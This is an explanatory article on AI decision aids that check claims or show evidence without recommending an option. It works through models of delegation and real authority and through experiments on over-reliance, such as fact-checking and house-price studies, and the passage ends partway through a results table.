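# Decision aids that check and inform but do not recommend, as an answer to dependence on AI advisers

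## How relying on AI advisers can leave humans deciding in name only

A decision aid is a tool, such as a checklist or a spreadsheet of costs, that helps people choose between courses of action. Newer aids use artificial intelligence to read large volumes of reports, forecast the results of each option and, often, name the option to take. A *recommending aid* names the option to choose or ranks the options. A *restricted aid* may check claims, compute consequences or bring up considerations, but it may not recommend an option or carry one out. The narrowest kind of restricted aid, a *verification-only aid*, only tests claims or plans that someone else has put forward.

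The case for decision aids that check and inform but do not recommend starts from the worry that, when competitors act at the speed of their AI systems, people may have to rely on AI advisers to keep pace, and so end up approving decisions they no longer make. This situation can be called the *delegation trap*, though the term is a label for an argument, not an established theory. Support for the argument is uneven. It consists of an economic model of bosses and subordinates, a few recent mathematical models, some experimental games and a fair amount of plausible reasoning.

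### The delegation trap, step by step

Suppose a government is in a dispute with a neighbour over a shipping strait (all the numbers in this example are invented). For each new move, its diplomats and military staff need four days to gather reports, argue about what they mean, draft options and brief the cabinet. The neighbour plans with AI and makes a new move every twelve hours. By the time the cabinet reads its briefing, the briefing describes a situation that has passed. The *decision window*, meaning the time in which a decision can still affect the outcome, has closed.

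The government now has a strong reason to get an AI adviser of its own. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI spreads through institutions, countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might be at a significant disadvantage against states willing to give AI systems more power. Speed is part of the reason, since AI systems can analyse data without a break and put new regulations in place almost instantly. This forecast about incentives is reasonable, but it is not evidence that any state has already lost out this way.

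Once installed, the adviser reads the reports and drafts a plan in ten minutes. The cabinet can still refuse the plan, but refusing now has a serious downside. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people must either let the AI decide and get better results, or insist on their freedom and do significantly worse. By that argument, people would be under pressure to defer even to an AI that shared human values perfectly, so making the adviser trustworthy would not solve the problem. The paper's present-day evidence shows less dependence than its conclusion describes. People already ask chatbots for medical and legal advice, but users in one study it cites had not handed over everything. They would rely on a language model for questions of property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not for divorce or civil proceedings.

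Officials then begin to review less. In the first weeks they rework every plan from scratch, but the plans turn out to be good and the reworking increasingly looks like wasted time. Suppose a careful review takes two hours. If one plan in ten contains a serious error, reviewers spend about 20 hours for each error they could catch; if one in a thousand does, they spend 2,000. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, have studied this as a problem of pay. In the account published by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative (an article partly generated by AI, according to its own notice), the compensation needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Some organisations may then rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers attentive. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) illustrates the same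 drift with a radiologist who, after the hundredth scan flagged by an accurate AI, just confirms the AI's finding instead of evaluating the image.

Officials who rely on an AI adviser may find it hard to go back to deciding for themselves. Checking a plan takes expertise, and officials acquire expertise by making plans, which is the work the adviser has taken over. *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this as two quantities that change together: a person's skill, which grows with use and decays without it, and the share of work the person delegates, which adjusts to how well human and AI perform. Without AI, the system settles at high skill. With AI, it can also settle at low skill and persistent reliance, and a sharp boundary separates the starting positions that lead to each outcome. The person can end up at low skill even though both adjustments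 aim to reduce the same expected error on the task. The mathematics alone cannot establish whether real ministries have such a boundary or where it lies.

Some evidence suggests, however, that people do not approve AI advice automatically. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiation, participants could use an AI as an advisor, as a coach that gave feedback, or as a delegate that acted for them. They bypassed the AI entirely in 45–57% of turns. Those with the advisor made its proposals more conservative, and those with the coach largely ignored the feedback. But the delegate achieved better results, which the researchers attribute to the absence of human adjustment, not to a more capable AI. Participants gave up some surplus by keeping their own judgement, which may be acceptable in a bargaining game. For a government that believes it is losing the strait, the same gap is a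 reason to adjust the AI's proposals less next time.

### Four stages of automation

Keeping the adviser out of the decision requires defining where the decision begins. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a widely used scheme, intended to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The table assigns the functions of a restricted aid to these stages, using the dispute over the strait as an example.

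| Stage | In the example | What a restricted aid may do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting ship positions, diplomatic messages and treaty texts | Surface considerations, such as a treaty clause that nobody has raised |
| Analysing information | Working out what the reports imply | Check claims ("the port can take ten ships"); compute consequences ("an escort uses up the fuel reserve in nine days") |
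| Selecting a decision | Choosing between a protest, an escort and a blockade | Nothing: it may not name or rank an option |
| Carrying it out | Sending the orders | Nothing: it may not execute |

The ban on carrying out decisions is the easier one to enforce, and it connects the subject to an older debate over whether advanced AI should be a tool that answers questions but never acts. The boundary between analysing and selecting is much less clear. An aid that computes the cost, delay and risk of three responses is analysing. If it also combines those figures into one score and sorts the responses by it, it has ranked them, even if nothing on the screen tells the minister what to do. Surfacing considerations is difficult for a different reason, because someone or something has to choose which of a thousand facts deserve attention, and that task spans the first two stages.

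Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of airline pilots, that a recommendation affects how people reason even when they can ignore it. It pushes them to reason backward, from the proposed result to the facts that might justify it. Support at the earlier stages of a decision is meant to let them reason forward, from the situation to a choice, using their own expertise. This is a hypothesis about how people think, and experiments can test it.

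### Formal and real authority

The cabinet in the example never loses the right to decide, so a description of its legal powers would miss the problem. It loses effective control over its decisions, which Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call *real authority* to distinguish it from *formal authority*, the right to decide. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

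Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects and suggests one. In the example the cabinet is the principal and the AI adviser stands in for the agent. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical until someone investigates. Some would be disastrous, so a principal who knows nothing will not pick one at random. With probability E the principal learns what every project would yield, and then she chooses her own favourite. With probability e the agent learns the same. If the agent is informed and the principal is not, she approves what he suggests, because his choice is at least better in expectation than doing nothing. The adviser's view therefore prevails in

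(1 − E) × e

of cases. Suppose the cabinet manages to inform itself about one decision in five, so that E = 0.2, while the adviser is informed in nine cases out of ten, so that e = 0.9. The adviser's view prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of cases. The cabinet really decides in 0.20, and in the remaining 0.08 nobody knows enough to act. Now give the cabinet a restricted aid that raises E to 0.6. The adviser's share falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, half of what it was, without any change in anyone's legal powers.

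The rubber-stamping here is not laziness. An uninformed principal does well to approve, and the model also shows why she may stop trying to become informed. Let B be what she gains from her own favourite project, and let α (a number between 0 and 1) be the share of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite. Her expected payoff, before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

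Raising E is therefore worth (1 − αe)B per unit. This is 0.55B with a middling adviser (α = 0.5, e = 0.9) and about 0.06B, roughly a ninth as much, with an excellent one (α = 0.95, e = 0.99). The better and more closely aligned the adviser is, the less reason there is to check its advice. A sensible use of time is thus enough to produce the shrinking review in the strait example. Loss of control also need not mean loss of welfare, since a cabinet with an excellent adviser may get good outcomes while deciding very little.

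One simplification behind the figure of 0.36 is that e stays fixed, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model the agent makes less effort when he expects the principal to overrule him. If e fell to 0.7, the adviser's share would drop further, to 0.28, but the share of cases in which nobody is informed would rise from 0.04 to 0.12. A human subordinate may well respond this way, but software has no obvious reason to, so a constant e is perhaps a more reasonable assumption for an AI adviser than for an employee.

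A more serious assumption is that the principal's information does not come from the same adviser. If the cabinet's new aid repeats what the adviser's system found, the cabinet will feel informed in 60% of cases but have an independent view in only 20%, and the adviser's view will still prevail in 72%. People are also poor at noticing this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a habit called correlation neglect, in which people treat AI advice as independent of what they already know although both draw on the same evidence. For example, a minister who reads a satellite report and expects a blockade may count the adviser's agreement as confirmation, even though the adviser may have relied on the same report.

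In one model, AI assistance helps when what the AI adds to a person's knowledge outweighs the harm from using it badly. This depends on the overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. With little overlap, even people who treat the AI's information as independent of their own gain from it. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse than having no AI, because they count shared evidence twice. With high overlap, the best decider is always either the person alone or, if the AI is strong enough, the AI alone. The model concerns AI recommendations, but a restricted aid that reports an estimate could lead people to double count in the same way. Independent sources of evidence therefore seem to matter at least as much as withholding a recommendation.

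In Aghion and Tirole's model, being informed means knowing the payoffs of *all* the projects. A cabinet with a verification-only aid can check only the plan in front of it. In the basic version of the model, this doesn't change who prevails, because a cabinet that learns the plan is acceptable still doesn't know whether a better one exists, and so approves it. Verification matters more when the adviser might propose something harmful. In a variation that Aghion and Tirole sketch in a footnote, one of the serious projects would leave the principal with a loss, and she can withhold approval until the agent has shown which one it is. She then approves whichever of the acceptable projects he prefers. Checking an adviser's proposals can therefore protect the cabinet from the worst plans while still leaving the adviser to choose among the tolerable ones. To shift real authority further, an aid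 has to inform people about alternatives, or people have to write the plans themselves and leave only the checking to the machine.

In an extension of the model that adds urgency, the principal starts to investigate only after she receives a proposal, and she loses profit each day she investigates. The shorter the life of the project, the earlier she stops investigating. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking at all. Overload has a similar effect, because a principal with many decisions to oversee has less attention for each. The cabinet's E therefore depends partly on how much time it has, and an aid that would raise E to 0.6 after two days of study does little for a decision due tonight.

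### The control test and the speed test

Two tests apply to any restricted aid. It passes the *control test* if the outcome still depends on the human's own judgement, especially when the aid is wrong. It passes the *speed test* if the human, using the aid, can decide in the time available.

Errors matter so much to the control test because agreement reveals little. If the cabinet approves 98% of an adviser's plans, it may be rubber-stamping, or the plans may be good. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents as one measure of real authority, but warn that agents won't propose what they expect to be refused. Cases in which the aid is wrong are better for distinguishing rubber-stamping from justified approval. Researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, distinguish two failures: *over-reliance*, following the aid when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*,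 failing to use it when it is right.

Suppose officials judge 70% of cases correctly without help. A restricted aid does well on the control test if they still get close to 70% right when it errs, and if a recommending aid in the same trial lowers their accuracy more. A fall to 40% would count heavily against the restricted aid, even if its designers had forbidden it to recommend anything, because people can turn a check into a recommendation by reading "no errors found" as "approve". An aid that everyone ignores would also leave officials at 70%, so passing the test means little unless they also improve when the aid is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study in which 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents in a question-answering game, the teams beat both humans and AI working alone, even though the humans chose poorly when to rely on their partners. The study recorded 387 decisions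 to hand over a question without seeing the AI's output and 1,440 decisions on whether to adopt a suggestion. A restricted aid rules out the handover by design, but people can still misjudge what it reports.

The speed test must measure the time until the human has decided, including the time people spend reading the aid's output and arguing about it. If the cabinet has twelve hours, a restricted aid passes if it lets the cabinet decide in nine, even if a recommending aid would have needed only one. Missing the deadline counts against the restriction, and so does meeting it only because officials stopped reading the aid's output, since they are then working unaided or signing whatever arrives. The time available ranges from seconds in a cockpit to hours or days in military planning, where trials have begun to time people working with such aids. It can also shrink. If the neighbour's next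 system moves every two hours, a cabinet that needs nine is too slow again, and the pressure to accept a recommendation returns.

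## A fact-checking assistant that shows evidence but gives no verdict

Fact-checking is a convenient task for both tests. Each claim has a known answer, so researchers can separate the cases in which the aid is right from those in which it is wrong, and they can time people as they work. The restriction is also easy to define. When people must decide whether a sentence is true, an AI that labels it "inaccurate" is recommending an answer, even if its designers call it a checker. A restricted aid only finds relevant web pages and quotes them.

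In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of aid at Google DeepMind. They were concerned with AI training, in which developers use human ratings to correct AI systems. These ratings become less useful when raters can no longer tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. The researchers built an AI to help with the rating and varied how much of its work the raters saw.

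### One assistant, nine displays

The test material was 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

The AI rater, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model with extra training, worked in five steps. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web for material supporting or contradicting each one, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained what the quotes implied, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. For example, to check a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C, it would look up how much vitamin C 100 grams of strawberries contain and how much an adult needs per day.

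The researchers ran this process 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. If 20 of 33 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%. This crude measure worked fairly well, since the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only about 60% of the time, less often than unaided people.

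The researchers used those 280 hard sentences to compare displays. They recruited ten separate groups of online workers, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI. Eight saw different combinations of its search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The tenth saw a debate, meaning two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Everyone could also search the web independently, and all the assisted groups read warnings that the AI might be wrong.

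### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the hard sentences for five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
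| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |
| Debate between two outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

One figure caption in the paper lists the unaided group at 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which also fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% for sentences the AI got wrong is an estimate, calculated from the 86% people reached on sentences it got right and the 69.8% they reached overall.

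The group that saw quotes without a verdict passes both parts of the control test. These raters improved by eight percentage points when the AI was right and did at least as well as unaided raters when it was wrong. The group that also saw reasoning and verdicts gained more when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lost about 16 points and misjudged more than half of the sentences, although they would have judged most of them correctly unaided.

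Three displays caused clear over-reliance, and each combined a verdict with reasoning, a confidence score or both. A bare verdict also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop could be due to chance. Perhaps people find a verdict easier to disregard when it comes without an argument. Removing the verdict but keeping the reasoning didn't clearly help or harm. This isn't very surprising, since a paragraph explaining why each claim is accurate more or less gives the verdict.

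The evidence for the quotes display is moderately strong at best. If the display had no effect, a gain as large as its six points over the unaided group would occur in about two of every hundred trials (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gain by chance. The quotes also beat the debate and the display of verdicts with confidence scores, but did not beat the other displays by a statistically reliable margin. The study could have missed a small loss in cases where the AI was wrong, because the standard errors in similar comparisons are about four percentage points.

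Search results alone had no measurable effect, so the benefit seems to have come from the selection of quotes. That selection was not neutral, because the researchers took the quotes from a single run of the AI, chosen from the runs that had reached the majority verdict. Raters who were never shown the verdict "inaccurate" could therefore still be reading evidence the AI had gathered in reaching it. This did them no detectable harm here, but an adviser could in principle steer people by choosing which true facts to show.

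Raters who saw the debate display did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than unaided raters, even when the AI's own verdict was right. They may have ignored the display. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence against setting out pros and cons in general.

The quotes display also had favourable conditions. The AI's verdict on these sentences was wrong four times in ten, which is a bad setting for any display that relies on the verdict. Suppose the accuracies in the table stayed the same while the AI became right more often (a strong assumption, since easier sentences would change the human figures too). If r is the share of sentences the AI gets right, the two groups would score

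quotes only: 79.3r + 64.0(1 − r)

quotes, reasoning and verdicts: 86r + 45(1 − r).

The lines cross when r is about 0.74. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the group that sees verdicts would score about 82% and the group that sees only quotes about 78%. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat the quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident. If only average accuracy matters, then, the case for withholding the verdict weakens as the AI improves. The case based on control doesn't weaken in the same way, because people who see the verdict still follow it when it is wrong, although it is wrong less often.

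### Letting the AI settle the cases it is sure about

The best overall result came from a system that combined the AI with people. The AI's verdict stood when its confidence was above 62%, and people decided the other 280 sentences by majority vote. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. The combined system was right 89.3% of the time when people worked unaided and 91.3% when they saw the quotes.

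This result depends on delegating most decisions to the AI, which settles 1,638 sentences, or 85% of the total, without human review. The restriction on recommending applies only to the other 15%. The published percentages imply that the system, at 91.3% accuracy, makes about 167 mistakes. The human majority was right on 84.5% of its 280 sentences, so it made about 43 of those mistakes. The AI made the other 124 or so, nearly three quarters, confidently and on sentences no human checked.

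Giving people more of the work would not have fixed this. Even in a later wave with more practised raters, their majority vote on the entire set was right 85.8% of the time, less often than the AI alone. The researchers also tried different confidence thresholds in that wave, and the best one was never above 75%. Only 611 sentences fell at or below that level, so the most accurate versions of the system still left at least two thirds of the judgements to the AI.

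People still set the threshold for how confident the AI must be before its answer is final, and so decide how much to delegate. But this depends on confidence scores that track accuracy. If an AI were often wrong when its confidence was high, human reviewers would not see the cases that most need checking. Jain and colleagues also chose their threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is. It is unknown whether 62% would be a good threshold for new material.

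The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably also overstates the improvement. The lower figure came from the first wave of the study. The higher one came from a wave that the researchers opened to everyone in their pool, including people who had done the task before, because they needed more ratings per sentence. Practice may therefore explain part of the rise.

### Practised raters gained nothing from the quotes

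In a third wave, when the pool had much more fact-checking experience, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the entire set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 hard sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly above what the less experienced raters had scored with the quotes.

The quotes made no reliable difference for these people. The combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the quotes, so the gain had almost disappeared. The full display, with verdicts and confidence scores, reduced individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% and brought the combined system down to 88.9%.

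The evidence-only aid improved the judgement of inexperienced raters but did not change that of experienced ones, whose judgement got worse with the version that gave recommendations. This is still a reason to withhold verdicts from competent people, but a weaker reason to build the aid at all. An official who already knows how to find the relevant documents may get little from a machine that finds them too. The quotes may also have helped less because the AI behind them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was mediocre. It is several generations old, and a stronger system might find material that practised people miss.

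Another experiment in the paper bears on the Wharton research described earlier, which treats vigilance as a matter of pay. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%. But with or without the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters, so under these conditions pay did not make people better at resisting a wrong verdict.

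### What withholding the verdict costs in time

The number of ratings per hour cannot settle the speed test because the available figures do not isolate the effect of the aid. Jain and colleagues report an average of 14.2 across the ten groups and 14.8 in the later wave in which everyone saw the quotes. The first figure combines nine displays with the unaided group, and the second comes from different people with more practice.

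The paper's appendix isolates the effect of assistance on time. Every form of assistance made people take longer per sentence than working unaided. Bare search results took the longest, and the quotes also added a good deal of time, perhaps because people followed the links and read the pages. The raters could all search the web anyway, so the AI's output gave them more to read without removing anything they had to do. The aid made inexperienced people more accurate but, by this measure, slower.

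Routing more than makes up for this. People rate 280 sentences instead of 1,918, so the combined system takes less human time than rating everything unaided unless the quotes make each rating almost seven times as long. But the saving comes from delegation, so a body that wants people to make every decision doesn't get it.

Checking evidence takes longer than reading a verdict, and the difference depends on how much there is to read. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 online workers claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Workers who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who read ten paragraphs from Wikipedia reached 73% and took 2.53 minutes per claim. Those who read a short explanation and verdict from GPT-3.5, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, reached 74% in 1.01 minutes.

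Judged on averages alone, the explanation is clearly better. But when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people with the paragraphs. Workers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Showing the paragraphs and the explanation together took 2.7 minutes and gave 43% accuracy when the explanation was wrong. With 16 people in each group, this difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that showing evidence with a verdict gives people the benefits of both.

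For nearly one claim in five, the retrieved paragraphs lacked some of the information a reader needed to judge the claim, and people who saw this incomplete evidence were much less accurate. People who judge the evidence themselves still depend on the aid to find it.

The difference in time was smaller in a more recent study with shorter evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third read an explanation that, according to the instructions, came from a different AI checking the answer.

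| What people could consult | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | AI errors caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Let a be the share of right answers that people accept and b the share of wrong answers that they reject. Accuracy is then 0.7a + 0.3b, and the share of answers accepted is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b). Subtracting one from the other gives

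b = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the explanation group this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.41.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. Per hundred answers, people with the paragraphs would spend about 13 more minutes than people with the explanation, catch about 12 more of the AI's errors, and wrongly reject about 10 more of its correct answers. Whether the paragraphs are worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They are if a false statement in a treaty briefing would be far worse than a needless second look, but not if needless second looks would push the decision past its deadline.

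The explanation in this study also shows how a checker can fail. It came from a language model told to justify the answer, and although it sometimes objected to wrong answers, people who relied on it missed most of the errors. It was nominally a verification-only aid, with a second AI testing the first AI's answer, but it acted as a recommendation to accept that answer. A checker told to look for mistakes might have performed better, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

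The paragraphs saved time here, whereas the quotes in the Google DeepMind study took extra time. This is probably because the paragraphs replaced the full article, which that group could not open. An aid that spares people some reading can pass the speed test without giving a verdict. But for answers that summarised or combined several points, people with the full article did somewhat better than people with the paragraphs. That difference, too, could be due to chance.

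This design assumes that people will read the evidence. In earlier studies of chatbots that cite their sources, only 10–28% of people clicked the links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) instead placed two documents inside the task window, next to an AI verdict and a certainty score. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents, which they did 83% of the time without an explanation and 55–57% of the time with one. Participants still adopted the AI's verdict in 36% of the cases where it was wrong. Every participant saw the verdict, so the study did not test how they would have done without it.

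In the first trial sessions for that study, people had unlimited time to judge whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI. To get people to engage with it, the researchers asked them instead to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and gave them five minutes per claim. They tried this with two more people, who paid more attention to the AI. Two people are far too few to prove anything, and the new question may have mattered more than the time limit.

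## Arguments for and against each option, without a recommendation

A fact-checker judges one claim at a time. A doctor choosing among diagnoses, or a cabinet choosing among responses, also has to compare the options, and quotes about a single claim don't help much with that. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a restricted aid for such choices called *evaluative AI*. The person picks an option to examine, and the tool presents evidence for and against it without naming the best option.

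Miller, a computer scientist, explains the idea with two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are proposing and gives you evidence on both sides, but never gives an answer. In a survey during one talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

### Why recommendations might take control

Miller's main objection to recommendations is that the tool, rather than the person deciding, chooses which options to examine. Suppose a doctor suspects one disease and the tool recommends another. The tool's explanation supports its own answer, so the doctor learns little about the merits of her first idea. Besides working out what is wrong with the patient, she must also work out whether the tool's reasoning is sound. Miller thinks recommendations encourage fixation, in which people look for evidence about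 one hypothesis and neglect the rest.

He wants tools to follow the way experts already decide. According to research he draws on, experts use intuition to narrow their options to a few and then look for evidence about each. In one study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

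His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine another diagnosis, and she makes the final decision.

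However, highlighting three diagnoses out of seven is a rough ranking. If the right diagnosis is one of the other four, the doctor may never examine it. A strictly restricted aid would present all seven equally, but the doctor would have more to read.

Miller limits his proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. He expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort, and he sees a real risk that people who ignore a tool's explanations will ignore its evidence too.

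### Adding up the evidence gives an answer

To build such a tool, someone has to measure how strongly each piece of evidence supports each hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a quantity called the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

P(x | h) is the probability of observing x if the hypothesis is true, and P(x | not h) is the probability if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it.

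Suppose the cabinet in the strait dispute wants to know whether its neighbour is preparing a blockade, and initially considers this as likely as not. Three reports arrive (the numbers are invented). Warships have left port, which is four times as likely if a blockade is coming. No supply ships have followed, which is half as likely. The navy has cancelled all leave, which is three times as likely. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are +2, −1 and about +1.58. If the reports are independent of one another, both when a blockade is coming and when it is not, the weights simply add up to about 2.58. This is the same as multiplying the odds:

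1 × 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6.

The odds of a blockade are now 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

An aid could show the three weights without stating this result, but a minister could work it out with a pencil, or estimate it from a chart with two long bars on one side and a short bar on the other. A program can do the same using the rule Le and colleagues give, which picks the hypothesis with the largest total weight if all the hypotheses start out equally likely. A complete display of the evidence therefore implies a recommendation, even if the tool doesn't state one.

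The cabinet can still reach a different conclusion if it has information the aid lacks. If it has good reason to set the initial odds of a blockade at 1 to 9, the same evidence raises the probability only to 40%. If the initial odds are left unchanged but an admiral knows that the warships left to avoid a storm, she can disregard that report, which lowers the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Le and colleagues allow for this with a multiplier that lets people reduce the weight of evidence they consider unimportant. Someone may also notice that a single order to put to sea would both empty the port and cancel leave, so adding the two weights partly counts the same fact twice.

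A minister with no such knowledge has little reason to depart from the total. She is much like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who does well to approve what the agent suggests. But she still has to decide how to respond to a probable blockade, and that depends on how much she values peace, trade and the lives at risk. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help with such values. The implied recommendation is therefore weaker when the aid assesses facts than when it weighs the possible responses.

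*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines the task as ranking all the hypotheses by the evidence for and against them. In its illustration, a medical system scores antiviral drugs and antibiotics at 0.40 each and a bronchodilator at 0.31. Yin and colleagues regard this ranking as the system's preference, not as a final decision, and they want users to be able to change the evidence and its weights. This would make the aid easier to challenge, but it would still be recommending treatments, because it ranks them. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment with users.

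### House prices: less over-reliance, but still a lot

Le and colleagues tested the unranked version on 302 people recruited online. Each person saw six facts about each of 12 houses, such as age and location, and divided 100 points between a low, medium and high price according to how likely each seemed. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI model was wrong about six of them, and the participants did not know how often it was wrong.

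One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction.

| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for an unnamed price | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
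| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The *Brier score* is lower, and so better, when people are confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones. The score for each house is the likelihood the person gave their answer, minus 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squared. Being 80% sure scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is wrong. Someone who put 50% on every answer would score 0.25, slightly better than the average for any of the three groups. The improvement from 0.290 to 0.267 is statistically reliable but small.

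Over-reliance fell by about 20 percentage points when people saw all the evidence but no prediction, while under-reliance rose by almost seven points. The differences in time could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the restricted aid slowed people down.

Its result on the control test is much less encouraging. People who never saw the model's predictions still agreed with about half of its errors. The true rate may be lower, because the paper's formula counts any wrong answer on those houses, even one that differed from the model's. The display may not have caused all of this agreement. The group that saw evidence for an unnamed price tended to ignore it and rely on the facts about the house, yet its rate was almost the same. Some houses probably misled both people and the model. A group with no AI could have shown how many, but the experiment didn't have one.

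The evidence itself can mislead. In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new people to explain their choices. For one house, every piece of evidence supported a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the true answer was high. For another house, the evidence for low and medium was about equally strong, and people noticed that the choice was uncertain. The display can therefore convey the model's uncertainty when the evidence is mixed, but it does not warn people when the evidence is one-sided and wrong.

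In the main experiment, people who saw all the evidence didn't report feeling more in control than people who saw the recommendation. Each person used only one display and had nothing to compare it with, so this is weak evidence against Miller's claim about control.

The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Let r be the share of houses it gets right, and suppose the rates in the table stay the same. Per hundred houses, the number of mistakes in relying on the model would be

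prediction with evidence: 17.8r + 73.9(1 − r)

evidence for all three prices: 24.4r + 53.3(1 − r).

These are equal when r is about 0.76, close to the 74% at which the evidence-only display lost its advantage in the fact-checking study. When r is higher, withholding the prediction would cause more mistakes overall.

### Income estimates: slower and no better

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a much less favourable result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that a person earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four people from a test set of 20, and saw 20 characteristics of each, including age, education and whether the person smoked. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right about 15 of those 20 people.

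| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence available on request | 0.230 | 51.7 |

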